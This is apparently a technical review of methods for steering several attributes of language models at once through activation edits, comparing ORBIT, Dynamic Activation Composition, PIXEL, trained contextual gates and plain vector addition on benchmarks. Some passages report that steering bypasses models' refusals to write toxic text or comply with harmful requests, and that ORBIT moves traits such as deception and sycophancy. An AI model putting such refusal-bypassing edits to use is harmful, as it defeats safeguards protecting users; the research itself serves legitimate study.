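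The worked example may explain why ORBIT steers traits better than tones. An unsteered model scores below 2 on the TraitFactory combinations, so most tokens probably start on the wrong side of most traits. All the gates are then open, and the target includes every requested trait. On ToneBank, the unsteered model averages above 5 on pairs and triples, so more tokens already have one of the tones, and ORBIT would rotate it away to supply another. Opposition between tones such as "concise" and "expert" would also contribute. Published gate values for each benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

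Some of the other tests favor ORBIT. Over 15 random pairs from all 13 traits, it averaged 4.67, against 3.51 for plain addition and 3.14 for the unsteered model, but its coherence was lower, at 84.9 against 88.9 and 93.3. With four and five tones at once in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 5.16 and 4.90, against 4.64 and 4.58 for plain addition. That comparison has no unsteered scores, so it does not show whether either method improved on the unsteered model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-scored the Qwen results on TraitFactory and ranked the methods the same way for pairs and triples, but reversed ORBIT and CAA for single traits.

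Coherence grades also call for some caution. In one published example, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about sustainable living while ORBIT steered it to be casual and empathetic. The answer's list of best practices included "Choose Kindness" and advice on taking care of one's body. The judge gave this answer 9 for empathy, 8 for casual tone and 90 for coherence. The unsteered answer, which stayed on topic, also got 90 for coherence.

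### How much the boost contributes

Ghasemi and colleagues varied the boost strength for all pairs of the main traits in Qwen-2.5-7B. The unsteered model scores about 1.7 on these pairs.

| Boost, relative to the calibrated strength | Trait rating | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rotation only) | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

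Rotation alone adds about 0.7 points and the additive boost another 1.1, so the boost accounts for more than half of ORBIT's effect on these pairs. Doubling the strength makes the boost over-steer, though much less severely than plain addition, whose coherence at double strength was 6.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, coherence for humor plus sycophancy stayed at 89 or above at four times the calibrated strength, so the safe range depends on the model.

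A separate ablation compared rotation alone, rotation plus a fixed boost that is the same for every token, and rotation plus a boost scaled by the gates. The gated version did best overall, while the fixed boost sometimes lowered coherence when steering several attributes. This supports giving each token only the correction it needs. Because all three versions include the rotation, the ablation doesn't show what the gated boost would achieve without it. ORBIT also edits every layer, while the CAA baseline edits one, and Ghasemi and colleagues think this explains why ORBIT can move traits such as deception and evil that CAA barely affects. Applying a gated CAA vector at the same places in the model would show how much the rotation itself adds.

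### Why not rotate for each attribute separately?

The appendix tests whether a joint subspace is necessary. It applies angular steering for each attribute separately, using the same planes, then merges the results by summing the changes, averaging them, or applying the rotations one after another in either order. In one sequential variant, the later rotation keeps only the part of its change perpendicular to the earlier plane.

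In Llama-3.2-3B, separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy raised empathy from 6.75 to at most 7.56 and left sycophancy at about 2. ORBIT raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44, with coherence at 89.7, compared with 92.8 for the unsteered model. Applying the separate rotations in a different order changed the result, as with other sequential edits. ORBIT avoids this because it computes a single target from all the gates.

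For "concise" and "expert", the pair with opposed directions, there was little difference:

| | Concise | Expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.75 | 7.50 | 6.63 |
| Separate rotations, averaged | 6.13 | 7.69 | 6.91 |
| ORBIT | 6.38 | 7.69 | 7.03 |

Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that the joint subspace gives ORBIT its advantage here too, but ORBIT beat the averaged rotations by 0.25 points on one tone and tied on the other. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is an average over 16 answers. The difference would then total four rating points. The separate rotations also have no boost, so if ORBIT kept its boost in these comparisons, that could explain part of the larger gap on empathy and sycophancy.

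ORBIT can also raise one attribute while suppressing another. With weights of 1 for "casual" and −1 for "expert", Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.50 to 8.19 on casual tone and from 7.31 to 1.41 on expertise, while coherence fell from 94.7 to 84.4. This combination is easy, since casual writing usually sounds less expert. Making a model warm but not sycophantic, which plain addition failed to do in Llama 2, would be a harder test.

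### Effects on general ability

MSRS and ORBIT both leave most of an activation untouched, which should protect abilities unrelated to the steered attributes. Jiang and colleagues found that MSRS changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 65.5% to 65.7%, and raised it on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, from 80.1% to 83.9%. Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy fell by half a percentage point. MSRS made the model about 17% slower per token, compared with 8% for CAA.

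Ghasemi and colleagues ran six shortened benchmarks while using ORBIT to steer one, two and three attributes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on mathematics stayed at 85% throughout, and accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 67% to between 65% and 66%. HellaSwag changed most, dropping from 69% to 65% with two or three attributes. Each shortened benchmark has only 100 questions, so that drop is four answers, and much smaller damage would not show up in these tests.

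## Dynamic Activation Composition: setting the strength at each token

MAT-Steer and ORBIT both set the steering strength for each token from that token's activation. Dynamic Activation Composition, an earlier method, sets it from the model's predictions. At each step it compares the likely next tokens with and without steering, and it steers strongly only where the two differ a lot. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim introduced it in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) to limit over-steering. For example, once an answer contains a few Italian words, a model tends to continue in Italian without steering, so the strength required for the first word can damage later ones.

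### A vector for every attention head and step

Scalena and colleagues steer attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. To build vectors for Italian, they write a prompt with four English questions and their Italian answers, followed by a fifth question. A second prompt has answers that lack the attribute. As the model works through the answer to the fifth question, they record the output of every head at every step. Averaging over 30 pairs of prompts gives the vectors for step $i$:

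$$\Delta_i = \bar v_i^{+} - \bar v_i^{-}$$

Each token position in the answer therefore has its own set of 1,024 vectors. The model gets a question without any examples, and steering adds $\alpha_i \Delta_i$ to the heads at step $i$. The vectors for step 10 come from the tenth tokens of other answers, so they depend on a token's position in the answer, not its content. The vectors also get slightly shorter at later steps, so even a constant strength steers a little less toward the end.

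### Three schedules that ignore the text

The simplest way to vary the strength is a schedule fixed in advance. Scalena and colleagues tested three such schedules on one attribute at a time, at strengths up to 4.

Steering only the first step usually failed, except for attributes the model already shows without steering, such as formality. When asked for two types of desert biomes and steered toward Italian, the model began its answer with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English: "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". In the paper's example answers, however, the same schedule produced French and Spanish at strengths of 1.5 and 2.

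Steering every token at a constant strength maintained the attribute, but high strengths made the text incoherent. At strength 4, one formal sentence began "Upon having having having having", and an answer about deserts was a jumble of Italian words.

The third schedule starts at a maximum and falls linearly to zero at the last token. It kept the attribute about as well as a constant strength did, with less loss of fluency. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also found that a decaying strength reduces the repetition that constant steering causes. But this schedule requires knowing the length of the answer beforehand, and the best starting strength still depended on the attribute. Text stayed fluent at high strengths when steering language, but steering formality or informality reduced fluency even at low ones.

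### The divergence rule

Dynamic Activation Composition replaces the schedule with a measurement. For one attribute at step $i$, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text so far without steering, and again with the attribute's vectors at strength 2. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. From each of the two distributions, keep only the likeliest tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a cut-off $p_{\text{top}}$. Merge the two sets.
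3. Rescale both distributions so that each sums to 1 over the merged set. Call the results $\tilde p^{\varnothing}$ (unsteered) and $\tilde p^{\Delta}$ (steered).
4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them and use it as the strength, with a cap of 2:

$$\alpha_i = \min\!\left(\sum_t \tilde p^{\varnothing}(t)\,\ln\frac{\tilde p^{\varnothing}(t)}{\tilde p^{\Delta}(t)},\; 2\right)$$

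The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows when steering takes probability away from tokens that the unsteered model favors.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, an English word and an Italian one. At the first step the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and steering at strength 2 reverses these. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.76$$

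so the method steers at 1.76, close to the cap. A few words later the text is in Italian, and the unsteered model gives 0.1 to the English word and 0.9 to the Italian one. Steering moves these only to 0.05 and 0.95, and the divergence is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.95} = 0.02$$

The vector is now practically off.

This calculation leaves out the cut-off, and including it makes the rule more abrupt. With a cut-off of 0.5, the merged set at the first step contains both words, and the strength stays at 1.76. At the later step, only the Italian word passes the cut-off in either distribution, so its rescaled probability is 1 in each and the strength is exactly zero.

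A low cut-off also raises the strength where steering matters. Suppose the English word falls from 0.45 to 0.05, the Italian word rises from 0.05 to 0.45, and the other half of the probability lies on many unlikely tokens that steering doesn't affect. Over the whole vocabulary, the divergence is 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.4, only the two words remain, their rescaled probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the strength doubles to 1.76. Scalena and colleagues also found that lower cut-offs gave a higher initial peak in strength in the model.

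### The cost of the probes

With $T$ attributes, generating each token takes $T + 2$ passes through the model: one unsteered, one steered at strength 2 for each attribute, and a final one with the chosen strengths. Ordinary generation takes one pass per token, so steering two attributes takes about four times as much computation, and steering five takes about seven times as much. The slowdown can be smaller, because the first $T + 1$ passes don't depend on one another and can run in parallel before the final pass.

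In exchange, the rule needs no training beyond extracting the vectors, and developers don't have to tune a strength for each attribute. They can add an attribute without changing the others.

### Language combined with a second attribute

Scalena and colleagues combined a target language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese) with a safety-related property that the model rarely shows by default. They also combined informality with Italian or French. Automatic classifiers scored each attribute. They measured fluency as the perplexity of the steered answer minus the perplexity of the answer the model writes when its prompt contains four examples.

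They report that the dynamic rule gave the best balance of accuracy and perplexity in most cases. Written examples did worse than steering. When the examples showed both attributes, the model switched language but mostly ignored the second attribute. Steering produced both, with only small increases in perplexity.

The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, it dropped once the answer contained a few complete words, and for the safety-related property, once the model had begun to comply with the request. Steering was still stronger at some later tokens closely tied to an attribute. The language switch was sometimes incomplete, and one Italian answer about fruit included the English word "Mangoes".

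The paper presents the two-attribute results only as charts, but its appendix tabulates example answers for single attributes. Each row below is one question, and each number is the perplexity of the steered answer minus that of the answer written with examples. Lower is better. The best constant strength was chosen after seeing the results, from those that produced the attribute.

| Attribute | Constant, strength 1 | Best constant strength | Linear fall from 1 | Dynamic, cut-off 0.5 | Dynamic, cut-off 0.95 |
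|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.84 |
| French | 2.32 | 1.65 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 5.26 |
| Spanish | 3.45 | 2.32 | 4.51 | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| Safety-related property | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.31 | 2.18 |
| Formality | 36.77 | 20.15 | 26.27 | 21.90 | 55.02 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the dynamic rule did about as well as a constant strength of 1 on the languages and clearly better on the other two attributes. It beat the best constant strength only on the safety-related property. That is a reasonable result for a method that saves developers from searching for a strength, though five answers are weak evidence. The high cut-off was worse in every row. The answer that should have been in French came out in English, and in another example a request for informality produced a formal sentence. Scalena and colleagues recommend 0.5, although they used 0.4 in the main two-attribute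 comparison.

The perplexity score depends on the attribute as well as on fluency, so a low score can mean that steering worked even if the text is no more fluent. For example, steering away from Italian at strength −1 produced a fluent English answer that scored 196,607 above the reference, because English is extremely unlikely after four Italian examples. In the two-attribute tests, Scalena and colleagues counted perplexity only for questions where the written examples had produced both attributes. The examples usually failed to produce both, so the averages probably cover a minority of the questions.

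These pairs are also an easy test of interference, since plain addition already worked for Kang and colleagues' nearly orthogonal language and refusal vectors. In Mistral 7B, constant steering at strengths of 1 to 1.5 also achieved both attributes. Scalena and colleagues compared the schedules with one another but didn't compare each pair with the same vectors used alone. Their results support the claim that the dynamic rule reduces over-steering, but provide little evidence about overlapping directions.

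### What a divergence can't distinguish

The rule treats a small divergence as a sign that the text already has the attribute, but it can also mean that the vector is too weak for this token. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds between the two words in proportion to strength, as in the first step of the worked example, but the unsteered model now gives the English word 0.999. Steering at strength 2 lowers that to 0.925. The divergence is only 0.07, so the rule applies almost no steering to the token that needs it most. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the English word passes in both distributions, so the strength is zero. A vector that has little effect even at strength 2 would be applied at almost zero strength at every token.

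A large divergence is ambiguous too, because steering at strength 2 can break the text, which changes the model's probabilities a lot and causes the rule to increase the strength. Formality is a possible example. The unsteered answer to the example question was already formal, so the strength should have stayed near zero. With the dynamic rule, the answer began "It is not within the purview of this text to make inquiries", and its perplexity was 21.90 above the reference. Steering only the first token also gave an answer that counted as formal, with perplexity 8.71 to 12.59 above the reference.

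With several attributes, the main weakness is that each probe compares one attribute with the unsteered model and leaves out the other vectors. Suppose two vectors oppose each other as "concise" and "expert" do, and each probe returns a strength of 1.5. Each attribute then receives a net push of only 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.83. The text is likely to lack both attributes, so the next probes again return large divergences and the strengths stay high. The vectors keep cancelling each other, and the text loses the protection against over-steering that a falling strength provides.

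Vectors that point partly in the same direction cause less trouble. The extra push makes the text show both attributes early, so both divergences fall and the steering fades. The rule can correct for this overlap after a few tokens because the unsteered model's predictions also depend on the text generated under the combined steering, but it has no such correction for vectors that oppose each other.

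The cap has a similar gap. It applies to each attribute separately, so the combined push still grows with the number of attributes. The excess lasts only a few tokens if all the attributes take effect quickly. A different probe could measure the vectors together by comparing the output with all of them applied to the output with one left out. That would take the same number of passes, but Scalena and colleagues didn't try it.

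### Divergence as a limit on steering

Two later papers use the KL divergence in the opposite way, to limit the steering strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales the added vector so that it shifts the output distribution by no more than a set bound. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers AI agents with vectors from their past successes and failures, chooses the largest strength that keeps the divergence below a threshold and holds the vector constant throughout generation.

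A limit of this kind gives less steering to a token whose predictions change drastically, whereas Scalena and colleagues' rule would give it more. The limit protects against broken text, but it also weakens steering on the first word of an Italian answer, where a drastic change is the goal. Neither rule can distinguish a wanted change from damage, because KL divergence measures how much the predictions change but not in what direction.

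### Steering only the first few tokens

If the strength falls so quickly, a developer might stop steering after a few tokens and save the extra passes. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this on the open model OLMo 3 7B, with Scalena and colleagues' rule as a baseline. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or only five tokens starting there. The tasks were safe answers to harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. They also measured how much steering reduced accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions.

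Steering one token generally preserved more accuracy than steering five, which gave stronger control. Constant steering and the adaptive rules achieved higher control in several settings but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy. Brief steering at the end of the prompt could also have a lasting effect, changing the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu add that the strengths from the divergence rule don't necessarily fall steadily, so steering for a short fixed span only approximates the rule.

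This seems to contradict the failure of first-token steering in Mistral 7B, but differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy. Zhu and Zhu chose the layer and strength for each task on separate examples, with strengths of up to ten times the typical activation length, and none of their tasks required a change of language. A model answering an English question in Italian could revert to English at nearly every word until it has written enough Italian. Each of the five tasks also steered only one attribute, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering several attributes briefly would reduce interference.

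### Setting the strength from the activation

Other methods avoid the extra passes by calculating the strength from the activation itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, ask for the smallest push that brings an activation to a chosen cosine similarity $s$ with the steering direction. Let $a$ be the activation's projection on that direction and $B$ the length of the rest. Then the push is

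$$\frac{B\,s}{\sqrt{1-s^2}} - a$$

or zero if the activation is already close enough. This smallest push can still be large. For an activation of length 10 with a projection of 2, reaching a cosine of 0.85, one of the two values that Yu and colleagues used, takes a push of 13.8. The steered activation is then 18.6 long. PIXEL applies the push at only one position, at or next to the last token of the prompt, in one layer or several neighboring ones.

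Llama-3-8B scored 46.3% on TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer when steered with the calculated strength, 35.2% with a fixed strength of 1, and 28.7% without steering. Qwen2-7B's rate of appropriate refusals was 0.66 with the calculated strength and 0.42 with the fixed one. The fixed version steered all positions and layers and was not tuned, so these gaps reflect both the calculated strength and steering in fewer places. Yu and colleagues steered one attribute at a time and suggest controlling several at once as a future use. If the directions for those attributes overlapped, the result would depend on the order of the edits, as it does with other sequential edits.

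Other papers also found that steering to a target has advantages over a fixed push. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a model toward compassion. At strengths of 4 and above, a fixed push lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while moving each activation to a target projection kept them no longer than the baseline. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that methods with a target for each token reach almost the same concept score on every token, while scores vary widely around the average under a single global strength. The parameterized steering of Ogasawara and colleagues also makes scores uniform by construction, but uniform scores don't guarantee better text.

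*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead adjusts the strength of an existing steering method to the context, so that it acts strongly only where it detects unwanted behavior. Combined with several steering methods, it improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

These comparisons usually change the total amount of steering along with its timing. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by holding fixed the direction, the strength and the share of tokens steered, and varying only which tokens are steered.

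Their first method steers the tokens whose activations have the lowest projection on the wanted direction. The second uses feedback from the text so far. It measures how far the projection falls below a set level, keeps a running average of that shortfall, and raises the probability of steering when the current shortfall or the average is large. A lasting drift away from the attribute therefore leads to more steering than a single stray token does. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also uses feedback control to adjust the strength, but it accumulates the error from layer to layer and steers every token.

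Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and toward fear or sadness. When only a few tokens could be steered, their two methods shifted the behavior two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or where the model was uncertain. For fear and sadness, the feedback method achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering only about half of them. As the table shows, steering every token against toxicity raised the perplexity of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2.

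| Tokens steered | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Where the next token is most uncertain | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Lowest projection on the wanted direction | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Lowest projection, with feedback | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

The same number of pushes did much less damage on tokens that lacked the attribute. One likely reason is that pushing a token that already has the attribute drives it out of the usual range. The result supports the principle behind Dynamic Activation Composition. Eshraghi and colleagues' method needs one dot product per token, while Scalena and colleagues' needs extra passes through the model. However, Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test the divergence rule itself, and they steered one attribute at a time.

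*Steering Without Breaking* is an exception to that pattern, since it tests adaptive strength on several attributes as well as on one. It studies diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, so its schedules run over those steps instead of from the first word to the last. It compares an adaptive schedule with a uniform one in four models. The difference was clearest in MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, where the adaptive schedule matched or exceeded the uniform one in control and kept perplexity lower.

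## Gates trained together over fixed vectors

The divergence rule and PIXEL both compute a token's steering strength from a formula. A developer can instead learn the strength from examples of the desired output. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) does this for two or three attributes at once. The method extracts a difference-of-means vector for each attribute, keeps it fixed, and trains only the gates that set the strengths, with every attribute's edit active during training. MAT-Steer trains its gates and vectors together, and ORBIT's gates need no training.

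### The gate and what it learns

The gate comes from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, who steered single attributes. At each layer $\ell$, with a steering vector $d_\ell$ of length 1, the edit to every token is

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell, \qquad \alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

Training sets the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ separately for each layer. If the weights are zero, the gate reduces to a constant strength. The gate has no sigmoid, so the strength can be any size, and a negative strength pushes the token away from the attribute.

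Hsu and colleagues train the gates on prompts that don't mention the attribute, paired with completions that show it. Training adjusts the gates so that the steered model gives those completions a higher probability. Ten such pairs per task were enough. With difference-of-means vectors, the gates raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 74.6% at the best constant strength to 87.2% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 75.9% to 77.5% in the 8B model. Training took under four minutes in the 70B model, while searching for a constant took almost three hours.

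A gate can also reverse the direction of steering within one answer, which a constant strength cannot do because its sign is fixed. Hsu and colleagues asked a model for a JSON object containing two rewrites of a document and an exact copy of it. Their gates made the first rewrite negative and the second positive, and left the copy nearly intact.

When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vectors with random directions in Qwen2.5-7B, constant steering scored 32.0% but gated steering scored 72.4%, more than the 65.1% that proper vectors achieved at a constant strength. So a trained gate produces much of the effect whatever vector it multiplies, and it is closer to a very small fine-tune than to a simple adjustment of strength. Gates don't always reduce side effects either. Steering toward refusing toxic requests lowered scores by an average of 13.4 points over all 11 tasks with gates and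 5.4 with a constant strength. Steering toward step-by-step mathematics lowered them by 3.1 points with gates and 8.0 with a constant strength.

### Why gates trained separately can fail together

Gurgurov and colleagues compute each vector from 900 examples with the attribute and 900 without it. They steer at every layer because later layers can undo an edit made at only one. They first train each attribute's gates separately, on 60 completions. A larger model writes most of these, and a judge model filters them. For language attributes, they use translation pairs.

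The single-attribute training includes an anchor, which penalizes the squared distance between the gate's output and the constant strength that works best for that family of models. The anchor stops the gates from closing altogether, whereas MAT-Steer's sparsity penalty pushes them toward zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the anchor raised the average single-attribute score from 81.9 to 86.6.

When separately trained gates are combined by adding their edits, each gate reads activations that the other attributes' edits have changed at earlier layers, and such activations did not occur in its training. Suppose activations have two entries, and the vectors for attributes A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. A's gate has weights (−1, −0.5) and offset 2, so at the activation (0, 0) it steers with strength 2. If B's edit at an earlier layer has moved the activation to (0, 4), A's gate returns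 2 − 2 = 0 and stops steering toward A, although the activation's component along A's vector is still 0. In general, an edit of strength $\alpha_B$ along B's vector $d_B$ shifts A's strength by $\alpha_B\,(w_A \cdot d_B)$, where $w_A$ is the weights of A's gate, and training A alone puts no limit on that product.

Joint training starts from the separately trained gates, switches all the edits on, and minimizes one shared prediction loss without the anchor. Each gate then learns from activations that already contain the others' edits. Starting from random values instead gave 72.1 rather than 83.2 on pairs in Llama-3.1-8B.

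The completions are supposed to show all the attributes together, but according to the paper's appendix, joint training reuses the single-behavior examples, so it is unclear where a completion that is both Polish and humorous comes from. This affects how to read the results, because gates trained on the combination have an advantage unrelated to interference.

Training a pair took about four and a half minutes on one GPU, averaged over the models, and the gates need no extra passes through the model when they run, unlike Scalena and colleagues' probes. But each new combination needs its own training run, and the user has no setting for making the answer a little more formal.

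### Success on pairs and triples

Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They paired nine output languages with seven behaviors (chain-of-thought reasoning, formality, humor, truthfulness, refusal, bias and toxicity), steering each behavior in both directions, for 126 pairs. They also tested 108 combinations of a language, a style and a safety-related behavior. Most prompts came in a mixture of languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the attributes and, for most behaviors, a relevance grade, so a low value for any one of them lowers the score sharply.

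| | One attribute | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 80.3 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Constant strength | 74.8 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
| Second gate trained after the first | – | 78.3 | – |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 | 85.8 |

Constant steering loses 25 points when a second attribute is added, and separately trained gates lose 19. Gates trained together stay within two points of the single-attribute score. Their score rises from 82.5 with two attributes to 85.8 with three, but this doesn't show that three are easier to combine, because the triples use only one direction of each behavior and leave out the hardest ones, such as informality and toxicity.

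Freezing the first gate and training only the second recovers 13.5 of the 17.7 points that separate training loses, so adapting one gate is enough to recover most of the loss. In Gemma-2-9B, the separately trained gates for excessive refusal scored 98.9 alone and the language gates all scored above 90, but together they averaged 1.4. On the same pairs, constant-strength steering scored 86.1 and jointly trained gates scored 99.1. Over all pairs in that model, separately trained gates scored 50.8 and constant-strength steering scored 64.7, but separately trained gates did better than constant-strength steering in the other eight models.

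The lead of joint gates over written instructions depends heavily on which behaviors are in the average. Models tend to decline when instructed to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests, and steering bypasses the refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, instructions averaged 1.7 on the pairs with these two behaviors, while joint gates averaged 88.4. Over the other twelve behaviors, instructions scored higher, at 89.1 to 81.5. In Gemma-2-2B the two were about level, at 80.2 for instructions and 82.0 for the gates.

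Much of the gates' deficit in the larger Gemma model comes from informality, where they scored 13.8, against 64.1 for instructions and 73.2 for constant steering along the same vector. Since the vector evidently works, the problem is probably in the gate's training. Joint gates also trail instructions on style behaviors when the prompts are in languages absent from training, scoring 68 against 79, though constant steering scores only 45.

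### General knowledge

Over-steering shows up most clearly on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and commonsense. These are average accuracies, in percent, over four pairs and four triples:

| | Llama-3.1-8B: two attributes | Llama-3.1-8B: three | Llama-3.2-3B: two | Llama-3.2-3B: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 74.6 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Constant strength | 32.0 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
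| Gates trained separately | 61.2 | 48.3 | 63.0 | 58.1 |
| Gates trained together | 65.6 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Three of the tests mostly offer four choices and the last offers two, so guessing would score about 31%. Llama-3.1-8B scored at about that level with two constant strengths, but still scored 62.9% with one.

Most of the recovery on pairs comes from gating itself. Training the gates together adds 4.4 points in the larger model and subtracts 0.8 in the smaller one. Joint training helps a lot only on triples in the larger model, and four combinations are a small sample. Even the best gated result is well below the unsteered model.

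### Closeness to a prompted model

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that gates work because they disturb the model's ordinary computation less. As a reference for ordinary computation they use the same model given written instructions, and they measure how far each kind of steering leaves it from that reference. The first measure is the difference in projection on the steering vectors. The second is the KL divergence between next-token predictions, read off the last five layers. The third is the distance between the two clouds of activations, after reducing them to two dimensions. For combined attributes, the results were:

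| Distance from the prompted model | Unsteered | Constant strength | Gates trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the steering vectors | 8.86 | 10.63 | 4.42 |
| Next-token predictions | 10.59 | 9.02 | 5.98 |
| Clouds of activations | 24.85 | 28.49 | 18.08 |

On two of the three measures, constant steering left the model further from the prompted one than no steering did. The gates came closest on all three. Weak steering alone can't explain this, because the unsteered model was further away. A smaller constant strength might also come closer, but the paper doesn't report one. The prompted model is also an odd standard, because it scored ten points lower on the pairs than the gates did.

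In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training raised the average product of two gates' strengths, ignoring sign, from 0.080 to 0.459. Two constant strengths of 0.5, the value Gurgurov and colleagues found best for Llama models, would give 0.25. Jointly trained gates can therefore steer strongly, and where they steer is probably what protects the model's knowledge. The share of positions at which both gates had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%, so at most positions one gate adds its vector while the other subtracts its own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gate supplies whatever amount of its attribute is missing, but it fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that gates can steer along random directions.

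Gurgurov and colleagues also compare the length of the combined push with the sum of the lengths of the individual pushes. The ratio was 0.74 with constant strengths, 0.77 with separately trained gates and 0.79 with jointly trained ones. They interpret the increase as less cancellation. But two orthogonal pushes of equal size already give 0.71 without any cancellation, and the ratio reaches 0.79 if one is a third as long as the other. The increase could instead mean that one gate tends to be much stronger than the other at any given token.

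### Plain addition with a layer for each vector

Kang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the contextual-gates paper, had got good results from plain addition a month earlier. For each of their three attributes (output language, conciseness and a refusal-related behavior) they tried four layers and five strengths, with 70 prompts per condition, and used the results to choose these settings:

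| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | strength 4 at layer 6 | strength 4 at layer 16 | strength 40 at layer 10 | strength 80 at layer 12 |
| Refusal-related | strength 6 at layer 14 | strength 8 at layer 36 | strength 80 at layer 22 | strength 80 at layer 28 |
| Conciseness | strength 6 at layer 14 | strength 8 at layer 36 | strength 60 at layer 22 | strength 80 at layer 28 |

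The three kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, and the overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length. Adding all three vectors worked better than written instructions in all four models. This is a somewhat harder test of addition, because two of the three vectors are added at the same layer. The scores for combinations appear only in charts.

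The comparison with instructions is weaker evidence than it looks. Addition beat instructions whenever the mix included the refusal-related behavior and mostly lost otherwise, and Kang and colleagues note that the prompted models often refused. In the contextual-gates experiments, instructions scored only 8.4 on that behavior even when it was the only one requested. The pattern of wins may therefore depend on which requests the models refuse and have little to do with orthogonality.

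A comparison between languages gives more direct support. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-related vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with that vector in late layers. Kang and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

Subbiah and colleagues applied style vectors at separate layers, and the vectors still interfered with each other. But they were at most four layers apart, and only one apart when both traits worked best at the same layer. Kang and colleagues placed the language vector 8 to 20 layers ahead of the others.

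### What a gate adds when the vectors barely overlap

Gurgurov and colleagues also find low average cosines between their vectors, but their constant-strength baseline trails instructions by 23 points on pairs of attributes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how that baseline steers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kang and colleagues add one vector per attribute, with lengths of 4 and 6, for a combined length of about 7 if the vectors are orthogonal. A constant push of 0.5 at each of the model's 32 layers could total 16 per attribute and about 23 for two, if each attribute's pushes pointed the same way across layers and later layers didn't undo them. The median activation in the Llama models has a length of only about 12. A baseline like that is likely to over-steer, so its gap to the gates exaggerates how much gates would improve on well-placed constant vectors.

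The two papers' results largely agree on the combination they both test, a language with the refusal-related behavior. Constant steering scored 84.4 in Gemma-2-9B and 79.4 in Gemma-2-2B, while instructions scored 3.4 and 1.8. Joint gates scored 93.1 and 94.4, about 9 and 15 points higher than constant steering.

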